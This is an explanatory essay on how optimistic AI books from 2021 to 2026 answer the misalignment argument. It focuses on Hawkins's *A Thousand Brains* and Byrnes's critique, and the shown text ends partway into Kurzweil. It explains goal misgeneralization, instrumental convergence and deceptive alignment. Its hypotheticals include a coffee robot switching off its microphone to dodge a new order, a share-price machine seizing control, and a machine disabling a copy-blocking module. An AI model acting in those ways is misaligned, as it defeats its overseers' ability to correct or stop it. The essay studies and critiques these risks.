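# How Optimistic Books About AI Treat the Misalignment Argument, 2021–2026

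## The misalignment argument and the books that answer it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from what its developers or users intended. The misalignment argument is the claim that capable AI systems may acquire unintended aims, resist correction and so cause a catastrophe. From 2021 onwards, as this argument was moving from specialist papers into the safety plans of large AI companies, a number of authors published books for general readers claiming that advanced AI will do far more good than harm. That claim depends a good deal on the misalignment argument being wrong, or on somebody fixing the problem it describes. The authors handle the argument in very different ways, and some hardly discuss it.

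Optimistic writers on AI could not easily have missed the misalignment argument. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) lists several earlier books on catastrophic AI, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), before turning to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

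Most of the older writing reasoned about abstract agents, with little reference to how engineers build real systems. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) tried to correct this by asking what could go wrong if companies reach human-level AI the way they build today's chatbots, by training a large network on text and then tuning it with rewards based on human judgements. Their version is a better standard for judging a book about present-day AI, because it describes mechanisms that an author can check and dispute. They acknowledge that part of their reasoning is "pre-formal" analysis of things that nobody had yet clearly observed.

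### The argument in three steps

1. Developers train AI systems; they do not specify the behaviour they want line by line. A system may therefore end up with aims that its developers did not intend.
2. Many different aims favour the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system with unintended aims would have reason to pursue those means too.
3. A sufficiently capable system could use those means to defeat attempts to correct it or shut it down.

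The outcome is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Popular accounts usually focus on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Ngo and colleagues start from a lower level of capability, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks.

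The steps describe possibilities and tendencies. To reject the conclusion, an author must refute at least one step. Showing only that a step is uncertain lowers the estimated risk but does not eliminate it.

### How training can miss its target

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make general-purpose AI. In deep learning, a model learns to do tasks from data, without hand-written instructions. A network of simple units processes an example and gives an output. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units, and the process repeats over a very large dataset. Engineers choose the data and how outputs are scored, but they do not choose what the network learns and cannot simply look it up afterwards. Ngo and colleagues call present networks "effectively black boxes".

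*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) splits the resulting problem in two. The outer alignment problem is to close any gap between the goal the programmers have in mind and the objective they write into the training. The inner alignment problem is to close any gap between that written objective and the objective the trained model ends up with.

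Outer misalignment means that the goal or reward written into a system fails to capture what its designers want. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

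OpenAI suggested human demonstrations and feedback as fixes. Feedback removes the crudest errors but has a version of the same fault. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which human judges rewarded a robotic claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

In inner misalignment, a system learns aims that differ from the one it was trained on, even though the reward can be perfectly good. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game. They rewarded their program only for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the program still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to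 the end of the level.

The researchers define this kind of failure with two reward functions. Developers train a system on a reward *R*. In a new setting it earns little *R*, yet it still acts capably, as if maximising another reward, *R′*. In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same score, so the researchers could not tell from the score alone which of the two the program had learned.

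*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the CoinRun result. Both sets of experiments offer optimists some support, because a little more variety in training fixed the fault. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the program's behavior. In the replication, a program trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. However, the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the ambiguity themselves, and a developer with a large model and millions of tasks may not know.

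Researchers disagree about how literally to take words like "aim" and "goal" here. Langosco and colleagues claim only that the program behaves as though it had the goal of going right. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so; a human designer did the searching. Training might likewise produce a network that performs well without searching, and such a network would have no inner objective to go wrong. They suggest that developers might avoid the inner alignment problem by preventing networks that search from arising. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks plan towards goals, but they expect future networks to plan much more, because planning is an efficient way to do difficult tasks and developers will want it.

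Another common objection is that a really intelligent system would understand what its makers meant. Ngo and colleagues reply that a system can understand its makers' wishes without acting on them, because the training algorithm determines its goals by selecting whatever produces low error on the specified task.

### Why different aims lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of many different goals to favour the same means. Stephen Omohundro set out the underlying idea in two 2008 papers, and Bostrom, who also wrote one of the optimist books, later gave it this name. A system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to sell shoes would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither would get anywhere if switched off. Russell's version is that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. But such a robot needs to survive only until the coffee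 arrives, so Ngo and colleagues worry mainly about broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods, large scales or unfamiliar situations.

Ngo and colleagues summarise a mathematical form of the claim, developed by Alexander Turner and others. Turner's group define the "power" of a situation as, roughly, its average value across a wide range of reward functions. A situation that leaves many futures open scores high because some path from it will probably earn the reward, whatever the reward is. Being switched off scores low because it leaves only one future open. They prove that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategy for a randomly chosen reward tends to lead towards high-power situations. The proof concerns ideal strategies and random rewards, neither of which developers produce. Later work extends it to some imperfect strategies and to agents that learn their goals, but these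 results are still far from describing a commercial chatbot.

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a system could be fully rational and still let people rewrite its aims, which would remove one important reason to expect resistance. But money, computing power and staying switched on could still be useful to a system while it has those aims.

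Resource-gathering could also arise without any such reasoning. Langosco and colleagues built a maze in which a program earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the program routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the surplus keys were worthless. Collecting keys had been a means to the reward, but it had in effect become the program's aim. Ngo and colleagues point out that many real tasks require resources, so training could reinforce acquiring them in much the same way.

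### Why correction might fail

People normally deal with a faulty machine by noticing the fault and fixing it. This could fail if a system has an unintended, long-range aim and can also use facts about its own position, including that it is a model in training and which behaviour its supervisors reward. Ngo and colleagues call the ability to use such facts situational awareness, and they warn readers not to confuse it with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

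Such a system would serve its aim by behaving well in training, because high reward makes supervisors more likely to trust and deploy it, and makes the training algorithm less likely to change the system's aims. Researchers call good behaviour for these reasons deceptive alignment, and it lasts only as long as it serves the system's aim. Penalties for bad behaviour may not help much, since they could teach the system to misbehave where nobody is looking.

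The argument gives less detail about how a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe. Ngo and colleagues concede that nobody can predict in detail how a very capable system would gain power, but they still consider the risk unacceptable. Kraus is less persuaded, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power. Cheap AI models could monitor the more capable ones, companies and biological laboratories could tighten their security, and a rogue system might have to contend with billions of people and many other AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Models had also come to distinguish tests from real use more often, an ability that deceptive alignment would require.

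### Misuse, jobs and bias are different subjects

A book can discuss the dangers of AI at length without addressing the misalignment argument, because misalignment is only one source of severe risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, sorts severe risks into four kinds by what drives them. In misuse, a person deliberately tells the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend, though the paper deliberately uses "knowingly" in a broad sense. In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing it. For example, a system that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

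Sorting the risks matters because the remedies differ. Against misuse, a developer can vet users, restrict access and protect the model from theft. None of these measures helps if the model itself is the adversary, so Shah and colleagues propose treating it as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security. They add that the risk areas overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company.

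Progress on misalignment can even make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a terrorist as well. They think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. So an author who shows that good people with AI will outmatch bad people with AI has said something worthwhile about misuse, but has assumed that the AI on both sides does what its users ask.

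Job loss has even less to do with the misalignment argument. An AI system can put a copywriter out of work by doing exactly what its owner wants. Even if every system were perfectly aligned, economists would still disagree about whether new jobs will make up for lost ones.

Bias is closer to the misalignment argument. A hiring program that marks women down because past employers did so has learned something its developers never asked for, which is how the argument's first step begins. But the argument also requires a system that pursues an aim across new situations and obstructs people who try to change it, whereas engineers who find a biased hiring program can retrain it without resistance.

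### The books

The comparison covers eight books for general readers. Each either mainly argues that advanced AI will do far more good than harm or explores a future in which it has.

- *A Thousand Brains* (2021), by Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who turned to brain research: the brain understands the world through thousands of parallel models, and machines can work on the same principle without inheriting human drives.
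- *AI 2041* (2021), by the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan: ten short stories, each with a technical commentary, about a world twenty years on that AI has largely improved.
- *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil: AI will reach human level by 2029, and people will merge with it by 2045.
- *Co-Intelligence* (2024), by Ethan Mollick, a professor of management: people get the most from AI when they work with it as a colleague, tutor or coach.
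- *Brave New Words* (2024), by Salman Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy: AI can give every pupil a personal tutor.
- *Deep Utopia* (2024), by Bostrom: if technology solved all of humanity's practical problems, people would still have to find out what to live for.
- *Superagency* (2025), by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the writer Greg Beato: AI in the hands of very many people will give them more power over their own lives.
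- *We Are as Gods* (2026), by Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler: technology is bringing an age of abundance, and people should learn how to live in it.

The books differ in subject. Kurzweil predicts machines far beyond human ability, while Khan writes mostly about classrooms, so it would be unreasonable to expect the same treatment of the misalignment argument from both.

Mixed and warning books are a different case because their authors already accept much of the danger. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI and synthetic biology to create enormous wealth, but they title their first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible". They also coin the term "pessimism aversion" for the tendency, especially among elites, to play down stories that seem too negative. A book that criticizes optimists in this way is hardly an example of optimism. Still, where to draw the line is a matter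 of judgement. The paperback includes an endorsement from Russell calling the book a "practical and optimistic road map for action", as well as praise from Hoffman, the co-author of *Superagency*.

### The test for each book

The comparison asks whether the author states the misalignment argument correctly, which step the author denies, and for what reason.

None of the argument's three steps requires machines to be conscious or malicious, though the most common misreading is that they will become conscious and come to hate people. The boat in the lagoon wasn't acting out of malice toward the other boats. An author who shows that computers have no feelings therefore hasn't refuted the argument.

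Kraus identifies three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. An optimist could use any of them to deny a step in the argument. If alignment is easy, training will seldom produce dangerous aims. If a misaligned AI would fail to overthrow humanity, attempts to correct it will eventually succeed. If problems appear early and on a small scale, developers may have time to learn from them.

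A book's reason for its denial matters as much as the denial, because an experiment or a detailed account of how a system works can provide support that a comparison with the printing press can't. Safety writers, the researchers and commentators who publicly take catastrophic misalignment seriously, also rely on a weak comparison. They cite evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced humans who use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues, who make this comparison themselves, admit that it would not "live up to intense scrutiny", and Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it and run tests.

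An author can respond to the argument in four ways, which are easy to confuse. The first is to rebut a step, for instance by arguing that trained systems do not have aims of their own. The second is to accept that the steps describe a real danger and propose a remedy, as Shah and colleagues do when they plan both to train an aligned model and to contain the damage if that fails. The remedy then has to work on systems more capable than the people who supervise them. The third is to reframe the subject by saying that the real danger is bad people, excessive regulation, or a rival country that develops the technology first. Any of these claims may be true, but none of them rebuts any of the three steps. The fourth is to say nothing about the argument, which is a minor fault in a handbook for teachers but a more serious one in a book that promises its readers superhuman machines within their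 lifetimes.

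## Jeff Hawkins: intelligent machines have no goals of their own

Jeff Hawkins co-founded the handheld computer companies Palm and Handspring and designed the PalmPilot and the Treo, one of the first smartphones. In 2005 he founded Numenta, which tries to turn findings about the brain into a new kind of machine intelligence. One of the sixteen chapters in his book *A Thousand Brains*, "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence", is about the risk that machines could wipe out humanity. It is ten pages long, shorter than his chapter on the existential risks of human intelligence.

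Chapter 11 is a short but real rebuttal of the misalignment argument. Hawkins denies all three of its steps, based on a theory of how intelligence works.

### The map and the old brain

The theory is about the neocortex, the wrinkled sheet that covers the human brain. Hawkins calls it the "new brain" and credits it with nearly everything people regard as intelligence, including vision, language, mathematics and engineering. He calls the rest of the brain the "old brain", the source of hunger, fear and the urge to reproduce.

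The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that the circuitry of the neocortex looks much the same in the regions for sight, touch and speech. Hawkins infers that every region runs the same learning algorithm. He adds that the visual region takes on other work in blind people, and that the human neocortex grew within a few million years, probably too quickly for many separate abilities to have evolved. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Jeff Hawkins*, he says the neocortex consists of about 150,000 columns, each the size of a grain of rice. Each column learns its own models of objects by tracking how its input changes as the eyes or fingers move. The columns then settle on a single perception by something like a vote. A person who picks up a coffee cup uses thousands of models of it, hence the book's title.

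Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and he compares the model to a map. People can use a map to do good or harm, but "a map has no motivations on its own", Hawkins writes in a passage that the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in his review of the book. Hawkins says the same is true of the neocortex.

Hawkins argues that human drives come from evolution and have little to do with intelligence. As an example, he told Fridman that the hummingbird in his backyard also cares about its offspring. He thinks a machine modeled only on the neocortex would understand the world but would not care whether anyone switched it off. He allows that such a machine might be conscious, but he doesn't think consciousness would give it desires.

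Hawkins accepts that useful machines need goals. Nobody, he writes, would want to send robotic construction workers to Mars and then find them lying about in the sun. A working machine also needs a body, physical or virtual, and some notion of what to avoid. He argues that designers have to supply all of this. In his view, a very clever car will not work out what matters in driving unless its makers tell it, and it will not grow tired of driving.

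Designers can supply safeguards in the same way. Hawkins's car follows his steering and pedals until it detects that he is about to hit something, then overrides him and brakes. He expects intelligent machines to have similar safety behaviours, loosely comparable to the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction.

### Two improbable things

Hawkins also answers the misalignment argument. He calls the threat "goal misalignment" and compares it to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and can't make it stop. The worry is that an intelligent machine might likewise accept a request, treat the order to stop as an obstacle, and go to any length to finish the task. Byrnes rejects the chapter but agrees that this description is correct.

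Hawkins replies that the threat requires two improbable things.

- The machine must accept its first order and ignore later ones. Since designers have to go out of their way to give a machine any motivation at all, he asks why they would give it that one.
- The machine must command enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. Hawkins thinks it would need to control most of the world's communications, production and transport. It could also try blackmail, for instance by threatening to launch nuclear weapons. But people already guard against human blackmailers by requiring several people to launch a missile and by letting nobody control the whole internet.

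The threat needs both, so Hawkins has to be right about only one of them. His case is also better than a general appeal to past technologies because it gives a mechanism. If intelligence and motivation are separate parts, and engineers build only the intelligence and choose the motivation, it is hard to see where an unintended aim would come from.

### Byrnes accepts the neuroscience

Byrnes published his review in 2021. He credits Hawkins with first getting him interested in the idea that neuroscience might lead to artificial general intelligence. He was working on how to make brain-like machines safe, and thought he might be the only person doing so for machines modelled on the neocortex.

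Byrnes corrects some of Hawkins's anatomy. Birds and reptiles have a pallium, a structure closely related to the neocortex, so the "new brain" is not especially new. Several "old brain" structures, such as the thalamus and the cerebellum, also contribute to human thought. Byrnes would instead divide the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a smaller part, including the brainstem and hypothalamus, that does not. But he calls Hawkins "correct in spirit" and takes the idea of a single cortical learning algorithm seriously.

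Hawkins's main complaint about people who fear AI is that they argue "without any understanding of what intelligence is". That complaint can't apply to Byrnes, who accepts most of Hawkins's account of intelligence and still believes that a machine built on it could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. He thinks each of the chapter's arguments is the beginning of a plausible safety plan, but that difficulties appear when someone tries to fill in the details.

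### What to write in the Judge

Hawkins illustrates how the brain divides its work with an imaginary conversation. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex calmly names two places where there was food before, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. At the word "tiger", the old brain releases chemicals that in effect forbid that line of thought.

Byrnes redraws Hawkins's account as a diagram with two boxes. The neocortex proposes plans, and a second part, which he calls the Judge, marks them as good or bad. He agrees that engineers could build a machine that pursues goals this way, but he asks what they should write in the Judge box.

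The Judge can't be another intelligent system that understands the world, because it would then need motivations of its own, and the designers would face the same problem again. Byrnes therefore assumes it is a fairly simple program written by people. But a simple program has trouble with ordinary planning. Suppose a robot has to build the infrastructure for a Mars colony. It needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. The Judge has to favour good ideas for finding lubricant, though nothing in its code refers to lubricants.

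Byrnes would solve this by passing value backwards from the goal to the means. The Judge starts with a high value for the colony. When the neocortex comes up with a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to a colony, the Judge stores a high value for the pattern of activity that represents the oxygen machine. The gear then gets its value from the oxygen machine, and the lubricant from the gear. Over time the Judge accumulates a large table of values for patterns that its code can't interpret. Byrnes believes that the human brain has a mechanism of this kind. He has no answer for how a simple program would recognise a Mars colony in the first place.

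One reader of the review objected that the Judge could be a complicated neural network that recognises patterns and needs no motivations. Byrnes replied that he was open to this and had kept the design simple for readers new to the subject. But he asked how anyone would train such a network, and whether they would show it thousands of examples of a machine accepting correction and thousands of a machine resisting it. Even with human judges guiding its training, the robotic claw learned only to look as if it was grasping the ball.

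Another reader proposed leaving the Judge out. A neocortex that learned without any rewards would be a pure tool, and Hawkins's map analogy would hold exactly. Byrnes had once spent a month or two on this idea. He lost enthusiasm partly because it gave weaker safety guarantees than he had hoped, and partly because people will want robots that do things. He had also come to doubt that the tool would be clever enough to be very useful. People learn to solve hard problems by breaking them into pieces and giving up on dead ends, and Byrnes suspects that they learn these habits through reward. He admitted that he could be wrong and did not want to discourage others from trying. If he is right, motivation is part of what makes a system good at thinking, and engineers can't separate motivation from intelligence as cleanly as Hawkins supposes.

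### Share prices and thwarted instincts

The design gives unintended aims two ways in, and they correspond to outer and inner misalignment.

Byrnes illustrates outer misalignment with an imagined machine that runs an American company. Shareholders threaten to sue unless the Judge contains one rule, that a higher share price is good and a lower one is bad. The owner reluctantly agrees because the machine doesn't seem very powerful. It makes good business decisions for a while, but it keeps learning, and over a year or two it works out how to break into the stock exchange's computers and set the share price to infinity. To keep anyone from undoing this, it copies itself around the internet, pays unwitting freelancers to mix and mail the ingredients of a pandemic virus, and breaks into military robots to deal with the survivors.

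The story is deliberately lurid, and it doesn't explain how the machine became so capable. It shows what the rule would favour in a machine that capable, which is a much weaker claim than saying the events are likely. Byrnes anticipates the objection that a share price is obviously a foolish goal, and asks what the right goal would be and how to write it in code. Because the Judge is simple, its code will only roughly approximate what the owner wants, and a very capable system pursuing that approximation may do things the owner would hate.

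Inner misalignment can occur even if the rule is perfect. The values in the Judge's table are estimates that it stored while the system was learning. They may differ from the values the rule would give if applied to the real consequences. The machine would then pursue things that its own rule would rate as bad.

Byrnes takes his example from a subsection of Hawkins's book called "How the neocortex can thwart the old brain". The old brain supplies people's motivations, including Hawkins's, and he would like people to overrule it. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan this for himself yet see no danger that a machine with the same design could do the same.

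This is a good point, but it creates a problem for the map analogy. A map with no desires can't want to thwart anything, so either the neocortex has aims, or the aims that conflict with the old brain come from the old brain's own signals. Byrnes prefers the second explanation. He thinks wanting to be someone children look up to is the same kind of thing as wanting sweets, and that both begin as instincts. If he is right, a system steered by a simple set of drives has learned aims that conflict with some of those drives. A company might do better than evolution, but the human brain is the only finished example of the design Hawkins wants to copy.

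### Interlocks

Byrnes favours safety features but doubts that they would resemble an automatic brake. To stop a machine from copying itself, designers might add a module that detects when the machine is copying its source code and blocks it. If the module is simple, it won't understand much about the world, and a more intelligent machine whose plans would go better with a few copies of itself has a reason to disable the module or get round it. An intelligent module needs the right motivations, so the designers face the problem of the Judge again.

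Nothing in Hawkins's car works against the brake, because the car has no plan of its own that braking would disrupt. The brake is needed only for careless drivers and unexpected obstacles.

Byrnes would still install the module because it would be useful in what he calls the machine's "early childhood", when it might do something dangerous by accident. Later, he thinks, designers would need either to give the machine motivations that favour the interlock, so that it would even repair the interlock when it broke, or to build an interlock so secure that no intelligence could get past it. He cites a proposal by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter and colleagues that uses nested airtight boxes, Faraday cages and laser interlocks, and suggests that it belongs in a film about a diamond robbery.

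### The coffee robot

In describing the first improbability, Hawkins says a machine would ignore later orders only if someone designed it to. The most direct answer is Byrnes's example, based on Russell's coffee robot, of a robot that ignores later orders even though nobody designed it to.

The robot's Judge values fetching coffee and nothing else.

1. The robot sets off for the coffee. Its owner comes towards it, about to say that she would like tea instead.
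2. The robot's neocortex predicts what will happen. It will hear the order, its goal will change to tea, and it will never fetch the coffee.
3. The Judge scores this future. Nobody has changed the Judge yet, so it still goes by coffee, and the future with no coffee in it gets a bad score.
4. The neocortex proposes another plan, which is to switch off the microphone. The robot will then not hear the order, and it will fetch the coffee.
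5. The Judge gives this plan a good score, and the robot carries it out.

Suppose the Judge gives 1 point for coffee and 0 for anything else, and let *q* be the chance that a new order arrives on the way. A robot that keeps listening has an expected score of 1 − *q*, while one that switches off its microphone has an expected score of 1. Switching off therefore scores higher if there is any chance of a new order, however small. The designers could subtract a penalty *c* for touching the microphone, and listening would then score higher as long as *c* is larger than *q*. But the penalty covers only the microphone, so the robot could still avoid a new order by leaving through the back door, where its owner won't find it.

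The argument depends mostly on step 3, in which the robot uses the standards of its old goal to judge a future where it has a new one. The objection from Southan, Ward and Semler doesn't help here, because Byrnes's robot isn't following a principle of rationality. It blocks the order because of how the two boxes fit together. A different design might avoid the problem, for example one in which the Judge didn't penalise a change of instructions. But somebody would have to work out how to build it, and chapter 11 offers no such design.

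The example also assumes that the robot can predict and prevent changes to its own goals. A robot vacuum cleaner can do neither. A machine as capable as the ones Hawkins hopes to build could probably do both, because a good model of the world would include the machine itself.

Byrnes agrees that a robot's makers should tell it to fetch the coffee unless they say otherwise, or simply to do what they want, rather than make it care only about coffee. The first instruction would need careful wording, since a robot that can't hear its owner hasn't been told otherwise. But he worries that installing a motivation may turn out to be gradual and error-prone. If most motivations lead to resistance, and designers can't install the exact one they intend, then competent and well-meaning people will sometimes build a machine that resists correction. Both conditions are guesses about technology that didn't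 exist when he wrote. Hawkins thinks a machine would ignore its designers only if they went out of their way to build it like that, but Byrnes thinks they would have to work to prevent this in any machine that has goals.

### Which of Hawkins's claims survive

Hawkins's distinction between intelligence and motivation holds up, and Byrnes warmly endorses it. It is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to become ambitious or resentful merely by becoming clever, but it does not rebut the misalignment argument, which makes the same distinction and concerns what a capable system would do to pursue whatever goal it happened to have.

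Hawkins's claim that a machine would ignore later orders only if it were designed to is wrong as stated. The coffee robot is a counterexample that relies on elements of his own account. It doesn't show that machines that ignore later orders are likely, but Hawkins's argument requires them to be improbable, and he no longer has the reason he gave for thinking they are.

Hawkins's second claim, that a machine is unlikely to gather enough power to defeat all human resistance, holds up better. Byrnes doesn't argue separately that a machine could do this, and his share-price story assumes it. Kraus's doubts about whether intelligence amounts to power are a fuller version of Hawkins's point, and nothing in the review refutes them.

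Hawkins weakened this point when he told Fridman that self-replication was the thing to fear, and that a good many people could soon engineer a virus capable of wiping out humanity, with "no intelligence required". If so, a machine with the knowledge, and perhaps some hired help, could do terrible harm without controlling most of the world's factories and transport. A program that had copied itself to many computers would also be difficult to switch off, even if it controlled very little else. Hawkins answers that people should never build self-replicating machines and should regulate anyone tempted to. He was thinking mainly of factories that build factories, which he considered at least a century away, but software is much easier to copy than a factory.

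### Harris, Fridman and the question of intuition

Hawkins defended the chapter in *The Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* released on 9 July 2021. Harris, a writer, has long worried about AI. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account of the conversation, Harris argued that people will build machines that think many times faster than humans do, so fast that even their makers will be unable to follow what happens inside them. He argued that with so much complexity, there must be countless ways to stumble into disaster.

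Hawkins agreed that there were risks but denied that they were existential. He said people who fear extinction confuse an intelligent machine with a human being and remember how humans have treated animals and one another. He expected such a machine to be more like a smart computer. Engineers could put bad things into it, he said, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that". The listener was not reassured, and objected in the account that every society believes there are things it doesn't do until its norms give way.

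The two men seem to have been arguing about different things, since Hawkins answered Harris's point about opacity with one about motives. Harris apparently offered no mechanism by which a machine without human drives would come to resist its makers. Byrnes's review offers one, which would have been harder for Hawkins to answer.

Hawkins returned to the dispute on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Harris had spoken of his intuition, and Hawkins saw that as the problem. He said he wasn't relying on intuition, because he was describing a machine he was building and understood well enough to know how it would behave. He compared it to a computer, which can run software its designers never imagined but can't decide to add a register (a small internal storage unit) to its own processor.

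Fridman disagreed with both Harris and Hawkins, pointing to the algorithms that choose what people see on Twitter. He said engineers understood how the algorithms worked but could not foresee their effects on society once millions of people used them. Hawkins replied that this was a different kind of danger, because no AI system had set out to harm anyone.

The register comparison is also weak because it shows at most that a learning algorithm won't rewrite itself, while the misalignment argument concerns what the algorithm learns. Hawkins's own theory depends on this difference. In his theory, the same simple circuit becomes a visual system in one part of the brain and a language system in another because of what it has learned. Someone who understood the circuit perfectly would still not know what a particular person believed or wanted.

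### Language models

*A Thousand Brains* came out before ChatGPT, and the machines that companies went on to build are not the ones Hawkins describes. After ChatGPT's release, Sima asked him in *‘AI will not destroy humanity’* whether it was really AI, and he said no. In his view, chatbots know only the statistics of text, and their understanding will always be limited unless they can move about and interact with the world. He named misinformation and warfare as dangers but saw no direct existential risk, and he referred readers to his book for the reasons. His company, Numenta, had developed a way to run language models more cheaply, so he was not hostile to the technology.

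Hawkins still held this view in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, the year after he set up the non-profit Thousand Brains Project to build AI on his theory. He says there that most current AI processes large amounts of data statistically and has nothing like the brain's structured knowledge of objects and places. His colleague Viviane Clay adds that people learn about the world first and then attach words to what they know, whereas a language model has only text.

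In chapter 11, Hawkins says that intelligent machines will be safe because their designers choose the motives. In the interviews, he gives a different reason for calm, which is that chatbots are not intelligent machines at all. He could be right about how people understand the world and still be wrong to take comfort from it, because the misalignment argument depends on what a system can do, whether or not it understands a coffee cup as a person does.

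The book's own argument is also harder to apply to large language models, because Hawkins's confidence came from knowing the mechanism in detail, and nobody knows how a language model works in that detail. Still, the way these models are built roughly resembles his scheme. Training on text gives a network something like a map, and developers then use rewards to try to install motives, so they face Byrnes's question about what to put in the Judge. They can also test the answer on existing systems, and researchers have since run experiments to see whether models resist being shut down.

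## Ray Kurzweil: research, markets and merger will keep AI safe

Hawkins expects intelligent machines to be harmless because engineers will choose what motivates them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has worked on AI for more than sixty years and is a principal researcher at Google, concedes that engineers may get this wrong. *The Singularity is Nearer* discusses the dangers of technology in only one chapter, "Peril", which is about twenty pages long and comes near the end. Kurzweil adapted part of the chapter for TIME as *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024).

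The book's forecasts depend on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. When he wrote, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, a doubling roughly every sixteen months. He expects the trend to end in the Singularity, his name for the merger of people with AI around 2045. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts that the astronomer Martin Rees once placed him at or beyond "the visionary fringe", but it also treats such speculation as an early hint of the alignment problem.

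### What Kurzweil concedes

According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Kurzweil divides the risks of superintelligence into misuse, outer misalignment and inner misalignment, which are standard terms in AI safety.

Kurzweil also concedes that people will not be able to check a superintelligence by asking it to explain its decisions. He imagines a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human and can explain its strategy. Even the best human player would not fully understand the explanation. He thinks the same will be true of most decisions a superintelligent system makes, however well it explains them.

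His other large concession is that military powers may neglect alignment in a race for superintelligence. They will have strong reasons to race, because superintelligence could decide wars and bring enormous economic benefits. He doubts that governments can usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability, because the basic idea of general intelligence is so broad.

The adaptation opens with a problem of control. Kurzweil asks how much discretion an AI system should have in choosing how to stop an incoming nuclear attack, if people have authorised it to do so. This is close to the worry about the sorcerer's apprentice. He then turns from the system's own behaviour to how people might use it, saying that it could also serve for attack. His next two paragraphs are about drones, autonomous weapons and hostile armies.

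In the adaptation, Kurzweil does not explain why a system with unintended aims would resist correction, though he does not deny that it would. The misalignment argument relies on this resistance to show how a fault could become a catastrophe. He gives several reasons to expect a good outcome anyway, some much stronger than others.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Kurzweil singles out "eliciting latent knowledge" as promising technical research. It aims to make a model give all the relevant information it has, when it might otherwise give the answer it predicts people want to hear. The knowledge is latent because the network uses it internally but may not reveal it in its answers.

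Suppose an AI system runs a refrigerated vaccine warehouse. The cooling fails at midnight and comes back at five. By morning the thermometer reading is normal, but the system has tracked the temperature all night and predicts that the vaccines no longer work. An inspector looks at the thermometer and asks whether the vaccines are fit for use. The inspector expects a yes, but the true answer is no.

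Suppose the developers train the system on 1,000 questions like this one, and inspectors mark each answer by their own beliefs, which are right for 980 questions and wrong for 20. A system that always answers truthfully scores 980. One that always predicts what the inspector believes scores 1,000, so training favours the second system. If the developers could identify and remove the 20 questions the inspectors got wrong, both systems would score 980, and the marks would give no reason to prefer the truthful one. The CoinRun program went wrong because of the same kind of ambiguity.

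*A guide to iterated amplification and debate* classifies this as outer misalignment because the training rewards answers people like, whether or not those answers are true or useful.

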